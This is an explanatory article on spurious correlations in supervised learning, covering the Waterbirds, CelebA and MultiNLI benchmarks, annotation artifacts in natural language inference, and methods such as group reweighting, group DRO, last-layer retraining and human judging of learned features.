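# Using human annotation to find and remove spurious correlations in training data

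## What a spurious correlation is and why labelled data cannot reveal it

Supervised learning is the usual way to build a classifier. People collect examples and give each one the answer they want (the label), and a training algorithm then adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels. A feature is any property of an example that could help to predict the label, such as the shape of a bird's bill or the colour of the scenery behind it. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, whatever the reason. If nearly every camel in the collection stands on sand, then sand is an excellent sign of a camel in that collection, but it doesn't help to identify a camel photographed in a car park.

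A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere, because the feature is not what makes the label apply. If most training photos of camels show sand, for example, sand is a spurious feature. A core feature, such as the camel's shape, does make the label apply; some papers call this a "robust feature" or "causal feature". A model that relies on a spurious feature is using a shortcut. Many remedies use human annotators because people know things about the examples that the labels leave out. The problem is easy to see in a dataset that researchers built to have this fault.

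### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one public photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, have the label "waterbird", and every other species is a "landbird". The scenery is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set the researchers put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

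| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each of the four cells is a group, which is a set of examples that share one label and one value of a spurious feature. Papers that use the dataset, including *Just Train Twice* (2021), call the cells with 56 and 184 photographs the minority groups.

A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for forest gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, or 95.0%. It gets the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for this classifier. The test set does reveal the reliance on background, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in it evenly between the two backgrounds. The classifier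 would get only half of those photographs right.

### What standard training does

Nobody would write the background classifier on purpose. But ordinary training can come uncomfortably close to it. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight in this sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it.

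Sagawa and colleagues trained models this way on Waterbirds and on two existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces labelled by hair colour, and the spurious feature is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by the logical relation between them, and the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word such as "never". They used ResNet50, a common image network, for the images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for the text.

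| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced, the researchers calculated average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their share of the training data. This average estimates accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set.

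These models had fitted the training data almost perfectly, with at least 99.9% accuracy even on the worst group. So the network had classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly and still did badly on new ones. It probably memorised these exceptions individually and relied on the background for the rest. A second run is consistent with this. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, before the network could memorise much, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the scores of a classifier that uses only the background.

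A feature can be a shortcut even if it would not work as a rule on its own. Gender is an example when a model predicts hair colour in CelebA. The group counts in *Mind the GAP* show that about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Most people of both sexes are not blond, so a rule based only on gender would do no better than always guessing "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. But gender still shifts the odds, and when someone's hair colour is unclear, a model can use gender to decide, which makes it more likely to misclassify blond men.

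A fourth dataset, CivilComments, often appears beside these three. It consists of reader comments from news sites, each labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group, such as a religion or a race.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

The definition above has two halves, "not what makes the label apply" and "can fail elsewhere". Researchers disagree about which half matters.

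*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) attributes spurious associations to confounding, in which a common cause makes a feature and a label occur together, rather than to a direct or indirect causal path between them. The test is to imagine changing only the feature and ask whether the label still applies. For example, a gull in front of a forest is still a gull. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example from medicine, in which a classifier predicts a diagnosis from patient records collected at several hospitals. The hospitals differ both in how common the disease is and in how staff format records, so the hospital is a confounder, and formatting marks come to predict the disease. Those marks no longer predict it when the classifier is used at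 a new hospital.

The other half is about stability. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. It assumes that examples come from several environments, such as different places, times or instruments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, so a learner should drop it. More exactly, a feature Φ is stable if the expected label given Φ = h is the same in every environment, for each value h that the environments share. One advantage of this definition is practical. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) point out that people can rarely write down the full process that generated their data, as the causal definition requires,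 but can compare one batch of data with another.

The two definitions mostly pick out the same features. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) explains why this happens in language. How often things occur together changes readily from one setting to the next, while the meanings of words mostly stay the same. But each definition also covers some features that the other does not.

Arjovsky and colleagues supply a case themselves. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

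- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. A regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. A regression on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.17 when σ² is 0.1. This coefficient changes with σ², so X₂ is spurious by the stability definition. But the association is genuine by the causal definition, because Y causes X₂ directly and no confounder links them. Similarly, influenza causes fever, but how strongly a fever indicates influenza depends on which other illnesses are circulating. Read literally, the causal definition makes even the association in Waterbirds genuine, since the dataset's makers chose each background based on the label.

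*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), a survey published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, gives an example of the opposite case. Tide height correlates with how bright the night is because the phase of the moon affects both. This is a standard example of confounding, but the correlation is stable enough to use for prediction.

There is some evidence that this matters outside toy examples. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used all available features with models that used only those that plausibly cause the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education and similar fields. The models with all features did better on every task, both in the domain that supplied the training data and in new ones. This means that not being a cause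 is a poor reason, on its own, to discard a feature, though the result doesn't justify using the background of a photograph to classify a bird.

In practice, the most common criterion is stability, or something like it. Bell and Wang classified 287 machine-learning papers and found that 44% explained spuriousness by failure to generalise, 36% by relevance to the task, 28% by social harm, 18% by what a human would use and 4% by causation. Some papers used several of these criteria. All five criteria refer to something outside the training set.

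### Why the labels do not settle it

An invented table shows that this is no accident. Suppose a doctor has labelled 100 patients ill or healthy, and two features, A and B, are visible in their chest X-rays.

| Feature A | Feature B | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 40 | 0 |
| present | absent | 5 | 5 |
| absent | present | 5 | 5 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 40 |

A classifier that answers "ill" whenever feature A is present is right 90 times in 100, and so is one that uses feature B. One feature is a shadow on the lung, and the other is the position of a small metal token that the technician lays beside the patient. (Bell and Wang recount a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a pneumonia model had learned to detect such a token, because hospitals placed it differently.) We cannot tell from the counts which feature is the shadow, because swapping the headings "Feature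 A" and "Feature B" leaves the counts unchanged. Any procedure that uses only these counts therefore gives the same answer whichever column holds the shadow, and that answer is wrong in one of the two cases. Adding a million more patients from the same hospitals would increase the counts but would not solve this problem.

Real datasets are seldom so symmetrical. In Waterbirds, the species always determines the label, while the background matches it only 95% of the time, so the 240 exceptions separate the two features. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states more generally that a model can tell the features apart only if the training set contains examples where the spurious correlation fails. Such examples are not enough, because someone also has to know that they are informative exceptions and not labelling mistakes. In a set with noisier labels, the background could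 easily be the better predictor. Even when the exceptions are labelled correctly, a large network can memorise them, as the 60.0% on Waterbirds suggests. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and most of them are not the one the developer intended.

Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed something close to a definition of spuriousness based on the data alone. In a task that requires understanding language, they would treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, and balance the dataset until none remains. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows two problems with this approach. First, a model can still rely on combinations of words. If the training phrases are "very good" and "not bad" (positive) and "very bad" and "not good" (negative), each word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can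 memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well leaves the same problem with triples. Second, if every combination is balanced, the dataset contains nothing for a model to learn.

Eisenstein objects that the proposal also treats different kinds of correlation as the same. If reviewers happen to love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" will correlate with a positive label. The review stays positive if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". A reader sees this difference at once, but it is a fact about English that word counts don't show. He concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

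So the missing information has to come from outside the input-label pairs. A person can provide it, since anyone who knows what pneumonia is knows that a metal token does not cause it. It can also come from other data, such as X-rays from a hospital that places the token elsewhere, as long as the sources have not been mixed together. Arjovsky and colleagues object that routinely shuffling datasets destroys this information. If neither source is available, the designer of a method can make an assumption, for example that a network learns shortcuts first. Using other data also requires an assumption. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that training across environments works only if the spurious correlations vary between them while the relations that matter for the task do not, and someone has to judge whether that is so.

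### Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

In Waterbirds, the researchers introduced the correlation on purpose, but annotators have also created spurious correlations in text data by accident. The best-known case is natural language inference, where the task is to decide how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it might be either. To build SNLI and later MultiNLI, two large datasets for the task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

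Nobody should be able to do natural language inference without seeing the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got 52–54% right, compared with about 35%.

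The workers' habits explain the result. One premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. A worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for her sticks as the contradiction, that she sells them to provide for her family as the neutral sentence, and that at least three people are on the dock as the entailment. Across the dataset, negation words such as "nobody" and "never" mark contradictions, added purposes mark neutral sentences, and vague words mark entailments. "Sleeping" is also a sign of contradiction, since it rules out nearly any activity in a premise, and so is "cat", probably because many of the original pictures showed dogs. The instructions may have reinforced these habits, because their sample answers included "animals outdoors" for an entailment and a purpose clause for a neutral sentence, and the workers seem to have copied the pattern.

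Models that read both sentences relied on the same clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The researchers could not solve the problem by deleting the easy examples, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign that the sentence is *not* a contradiction.

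Models built since 2018 still pick up these artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the top words for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model, which is unsurprising because SNLI has not changed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) is more telling because language models, not crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses, and a classifier could still guess many of the labels without the premise.

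Schwartz and Stanovsky note that one could call the word "not" a genuine sign of contradiction just as well as a spurious feature, since negating a sentence is an ordinary way to contradict it. Someone has to decide which it is, because the labels don't show this.

### Five requests to an annotator

The simplest task for annotators is to label the suspected feature, for example by recording whether the bird in each photograph is in front of land or water. If nobody suspects a feature yet, annotators can inspect a trained model and judge whether the features it has learned belong to the object or to its surroundings. They can also mark a rationale, which is the words or image region that count as evidence for the label. A more laborious task is to rewrite an example with as few changes as possible so that a different label applies. A dataset that includes these edited copies is called counterfactually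 augmented data. Annotators can also explain a label by unmeasured variables, which are causes that the dataset does not record, such as the hospital that a patient record came from.

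## Labelling the suspected feature in each example

After someone names a suspect feature, annotators record its value for every example. This value and the example's existing label together determine the example's group. Researchers use the group labels only to guide training and to test the model, and the finished model does not take them as input.

The amount of work depends on the feature. Sagawa and colleagues needed no annotators for their three datasets. They had chosen the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA already came with a gender label for each face, and they could label the MultiNLI examples by searching for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". If the suspected feature were the lighting in a photograph, someone would have to look at every image.

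Developers can use the labels to balance the groups, minimise the loss on the worst-performing group, or refit only the last layer of a trained network.

### Balancing the groups

The simplest option is subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 photographs per group, or 224 in total, and removes 95% of the training set. Each kind of bird now appears equally often on land and on water, so the background no longer helps to predict the label.

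Reweighting keeps every photograph but changes how much each one counts. If there are n examples in G groups, each example in group g gets the weight

w_g = n / (G × n_g),

where n_g is the size of the group. For Waterbirds this gives:

- landbirds on land: 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) = 0.34
- landbirds on water: 4,795 / (4 × 184) = 6.52
- waterbirds on land: 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.41
- waterbirds on water: 4,795 / (4 × 1,057) = 1.13

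Each group now has the same total weight, about 1,199, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background classifies 95.0% of the training photographs correctly when all photographs count equally, but its accuracy falls to 50% with these weights.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both options with standard training and with group DRO, which the next part explains. They used ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and got these worst-group test accuracies:

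| Dataset | Standard training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Subsampling did about as well as reweighting with much less data, and it trained about seven times faster than group DRO. It also needed less care about when to stop training. In a small simulation, the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, because a large enough model can memorise rare examples regardless of their weight.

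Standard training scores much higher on Waterbirds in this table than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first reported, probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a held-out set. That requires group labels for the held-out set, so even standard training benefits from the annotation. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell, on average across the four datasets, by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

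### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Balancing fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, but a small group isn't always a hard one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, sets the weights by how badly the model is doing on each group. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss over the training examples in group g. Group DRO minimises the largest of these losses, instead of the overall average:

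min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

An equivalent form gives each group a weight q_g, where the weights are at least zero and add up to one:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ).

The two forms agree because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An earlier algorithm did select the worst group outright at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually and repeats four steps:

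1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances for each, then draw an example from it and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(η ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to q_g.

For Waterbirds, suppose all four weights start at 0.25, η is 0.1, and the groups have these invented losses: 0.1 for landbirds on land, 1.0 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. One update of each group multiplies the weights by 1.01, 1.11, 1.22 and 1.02. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.23, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.23. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be 0.09, 0.22, 0.59 and 0.10, and waterbirds on land would have more influence than the other three groups together.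 In practice, the model improves on that group as its weight rises, and the weight then shifts to whichever group is now worst.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with reweighting that samples every group equally often. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and equal sampling had 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than standard training, which got 66.4%. The researchers think equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

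When the loss is a convex function of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points where group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and no fixed weighting gets below 1.0.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

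Group DRO achieved little when Sagawa and colleagues first applied it with ordinary settings. It minimizes the largest group loss, but a large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. The network is then already nearly optimal for group DRO, even if it does badly on new photographs.

The remedy is regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The researchers tried two kinds. In the first, they raised the coefficient of the penalty on large parameter values from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In the second, they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for images and three for text. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

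| Setting | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Ordinary | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Standard training | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Standard training | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

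(The researchers also tried strong penalties on MultiNLI, but these didn't help.)

A regularised network can't classify every training example correctly, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty, standard training reached only 35.7% training accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group. Regularisation alone therefore makes the problem worse, and it helps only when combined with an objective that protects the small groups.

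Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Under group DRO with the strong penalty, this loss was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps giving the small group more weight even after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

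### Refitting only the last layer

Both balancing and group DRO train the whole network with group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this is often unnecessary. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds in the standard way and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test photographs and 93.7% on the grey ones. For another network, trained without any minority examples, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. So these networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the scenery too much weight when both were present.

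In most classifiers these weights are in the final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers (its features), and the last layer adds them up with one weight each to score every label. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take a separate held-out set that has group labels, keep all of its smallest group, and subsample the other groups to the same size.
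3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on the features of these balanced examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat the fit ten times on different random subsamples and average the weights.

The researchers also refitted the layer on group-balanced training data instead of held-out data. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases, but held-out data worked better:

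| Dataset | Before refitting | Refitted on training data | Refitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 70.1% |

With held-out data, average accuracy fell by between 0.7 points (MultiNLI) and 4.9 points (CivilComments).

Held-out data probably works better because the network has already memorised the rare training examples, so their features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to refit the layer, the result rose from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments and from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

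Refitting can only use features that the network already has. The networks in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Without that pretraining, refitting reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds. Fitting a last layer to ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, reached 88.7%. Much of the network's ability to recognise birds therefore came from ImageNet, and refitting may help less in a specialised field that has no such collection. Pretraining matters less on CelebA, where refitting reached 85.0% without it.

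Newer methods that use group labels have added little on these benchmarks. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalise the last layer for relying on the directions in which groups with the same label differ. They reported 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO in 2019. Differences of a few points mean little because results for the same method vary more than that between papers. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%, Idrissi and colleagues reported 87.1%, and Park and colleagues list 78.6%, from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

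### Labelling fewer examples

Deep Feature Reweighting reduces annotation because it needs group labels only for the held-out set. In the standard splits, that set is about 11% of the combined training and held-out examples for CelebA, 14% for CivilComments, 20% for Waterbirds and 29% for MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds figure is somewhat optimistic, however, because Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird in the held-out set evenly between land and water. A random sample of the same size, about 1,200 photographs, would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. Developers who don't build their own dataset would have to label many more examples to find enough of the rare ones.

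Another way to save labels is to train a second model to predict them. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on a few examples labelled with the suspected feature, uses it to label the rest, and then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. The network also learns from unlabelled examples, with its confident predictions treated as correct. This is risky when one group is rare, because predictions become confident for the common groups first, and the network then learns mostly from those groups. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that every group contributes about the same number of examples. In one CelebA run, switching from a single threshold to separate ones raised the share of blond men among the examples used from 0.68% to 29.5%.

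The next table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO when every training example has a true group label. The last column gives the number of group labels used for the 5% results, calculated from the sizes of the held-out sets.

| Dataset | Group DRO, all labels | Predictor, whole held-out set | Predictor, 5% of held-out set | Labels in the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2% | 89.0% | 87.1% | about 60 |
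| CelebA | 88.5% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 993 |
| MultiNLI | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 4,123 |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% | about 2,260 |

So about 1,000 labels on CelebA, or 0.5% of the photographs, cost less than two points of worst-group accuracy.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, September 2026) merged the two stages. Its predictor gives each unlabelled example a probability of belonging to each group, and the example counts towards each group's loss in that proportion. The method is "bilevel" because it nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one fits the last layer by group DRO, using the current probabilities. The outer one adjusts the predictor and the earlier layers to lower the resulting classifier's worst-group loss on examples with true group labels. The predictor therefore learns to form groups that help the classifier,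 even if it sometimes predicts the feature incorrectly.

Shen and colleagues used group labels for 15% of the held-out set on CelebA and 3% on CivilComments. Their tests are harder than the usual ones because they also change the examples within the smallest group, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. Worst-group accuracy was 76.7% on CelebA and 68.2% on CivilComments, compared with 58.6% and 27.4% for Nam and colleagues' method. On a third dataset, of coloured digits, the difference was small (71.7% and 70.0%). A related method of theirs, which uses full group labels, scored 82.8% on the CelebA test but only 57.4% on CivilComments. The extra labels are unlikely to have lowered the score, so other differences between the methods must also affect the results.

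### When the group labels are wrong

Even a low error rate can mislabel much of a small group. Suppose annotators record the wrong background for 5% of the photographs in every Waterbirds group. They would correctly label 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but would also put 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water in that group. Half of the group would then be wrong, and after reweighting, the real waterbirds on land would have only about half of their intended influence. Errors that depend on the bird could do more damage. If an annotator assumes that the blurry background behind a duck must be water, the group of 56 could almost disappear.

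The results of Nam and colleagues suggest that training can work well even when many group labels are wrong. With group labels for 5% of the CelebA held-out set, their predictor correctly identified 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. If these rates apply to the whole training set, the predicted group of "blond men" contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Yet the final worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, less than two points below group DRO with correct labels. This may be because men make up 39% of the predicted group but only 6% of blond people in the whole dataset, so giving the group more weight still gives blond men more weight. Better labels seemed to help. With twice as many group labels, the predictor recognised 83.6% of blond men and worst-group accuracy rose to 90.0%.

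A related mistake is to label the wrong feature. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant features, such as smiling and glasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same strong penalty. Labelling a feature close to the right one still worked much better than labelling none, although lipstick is an unusually good stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities.

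### Features that nobody named

These methods protect only against features someone has named. Balancing the Waterbirds groups removes the link between bird and background, but not, for example, a link between bird and camera angle, and this kind of repair can even strengthen another shortcut.

The CelebA test by Shen and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They removed every blond man with glasses from the training and held-out data, and kept only blond men with glasses in the test set. Group DRO had correct gender labels for every training example but no labels for glasses, and its worst-group accuracy was 59.2%. Refitting the last layer gave 65.5%. A method that makes the classifier tolerate small changes to the features of each training example reached 82.8% on the same test, so the photographs were not impossibly hard to classify.

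Labelling more features helps only up to a point, because every additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. The lipstick experiment, with five features and two hair colours, had 64 groups. Ten features would give 2,048, or an average of 79 photographs per group for CelebA's 162,770. Many of the rare combinations would have no examples, and neither reweighting nor group DRO can work on an empty group.

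## Judging the features a trained model has learned

Developers can also train the model in the standard way first, find out which features it responds to, and then ask people whether each one belongs to the task. Nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance, and one judgement covers every example that contains the feature. For instance, a worker has to decide only once that water isn't part of an otter, not separately for each otter photograph.

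### Salient ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, so nobody could list the likely shortcuts for all of them. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used the neurons of a trained network as candidate shortcuts. The network was a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with small alterations designed to fool the network. The neurons of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can see and name.

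The layer just before the output has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so the researchers kept the five that contribute most to each class's score. To calculate a neuron's contribution, they averaged its activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, then multiplied the average by the weight that connects the neuron to the class score. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0, while one with an average activation of 0.1 and a weight of 3 contributes 0.3.

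An earlier method instead chose the neurons that best predicted the network's mistakes. This misses shortcuts that give correct answers on the dataset. For example, if every drake in the dataset is on water, relying on water causes no mistakes on drakes.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then judged each neuron from two panels. One panel showed what the neuron responds to:

- the five images of the class that activate it most
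- a heatmap for each image, with the pixels that matter most to the neuron in red
- a version of each image that an algorithm had altered to activate the neuron even more, which exaggerates the pattern

The altered images help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

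The other panel described the class with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three sample photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each neuron, and a neuron counted as spurious if most of them chose "separate objects" or "background".

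Singla and Feizi had workers judge five neurons for each of 232 classes. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Neurons ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so judging more neurons per class would probably have found more spurious ones.

Workers judged each neuron from five images, but the researchers applied the verdict to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. To check this, they showed workers the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest among the 65, and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers said yes. This confirms that the pattern recurs, but it doesn't test whether the first group of workers was right to call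 it spurious. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) objects that such judgements are subjective and expensive, and that people may pick attributes that are present only by chance.

Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to test other networks, adding mild noise to the highlighted regions and measuring how far accuracy fell. An ordinary ResNet50 classified 95.4% of the drakes correctly without noise. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for a core region, such as the bird's head.

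### Ranking images by their spurious cues

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs spurious, over 357 classes. The researchers then used the judged neurons to sort the photographs. The spuriosity of an image x in class c is

(1/|S(c)|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where S(c) is the set of neurons that workers judged spurious for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. If a class has two spurious neurons, and an image is 2 standard deviations above average on one and 1 above on the other, its spuriosity is 1.5. Otters in rippling water come near the top of their class and otters on land near the bottom. The bottom of the ranking is thus a rough substitute for a minority group, without anyone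 labelling the background of a single photograph.

Moayeri and colleagues compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in each class and the ten with the lowest. Every model did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 points. The gaps for individual classes were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This supports using one network's neurons to find the shortcuts of others.

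To reduce the gap, the researchers refitted only the final layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done, but they used the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. They stopped when the gap fell below 5 points. Over five networks, this reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Refitting on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. The researchers used the same neurons to choose the training images and define the test, so the result concerns only the shortcuts workers had already identified.

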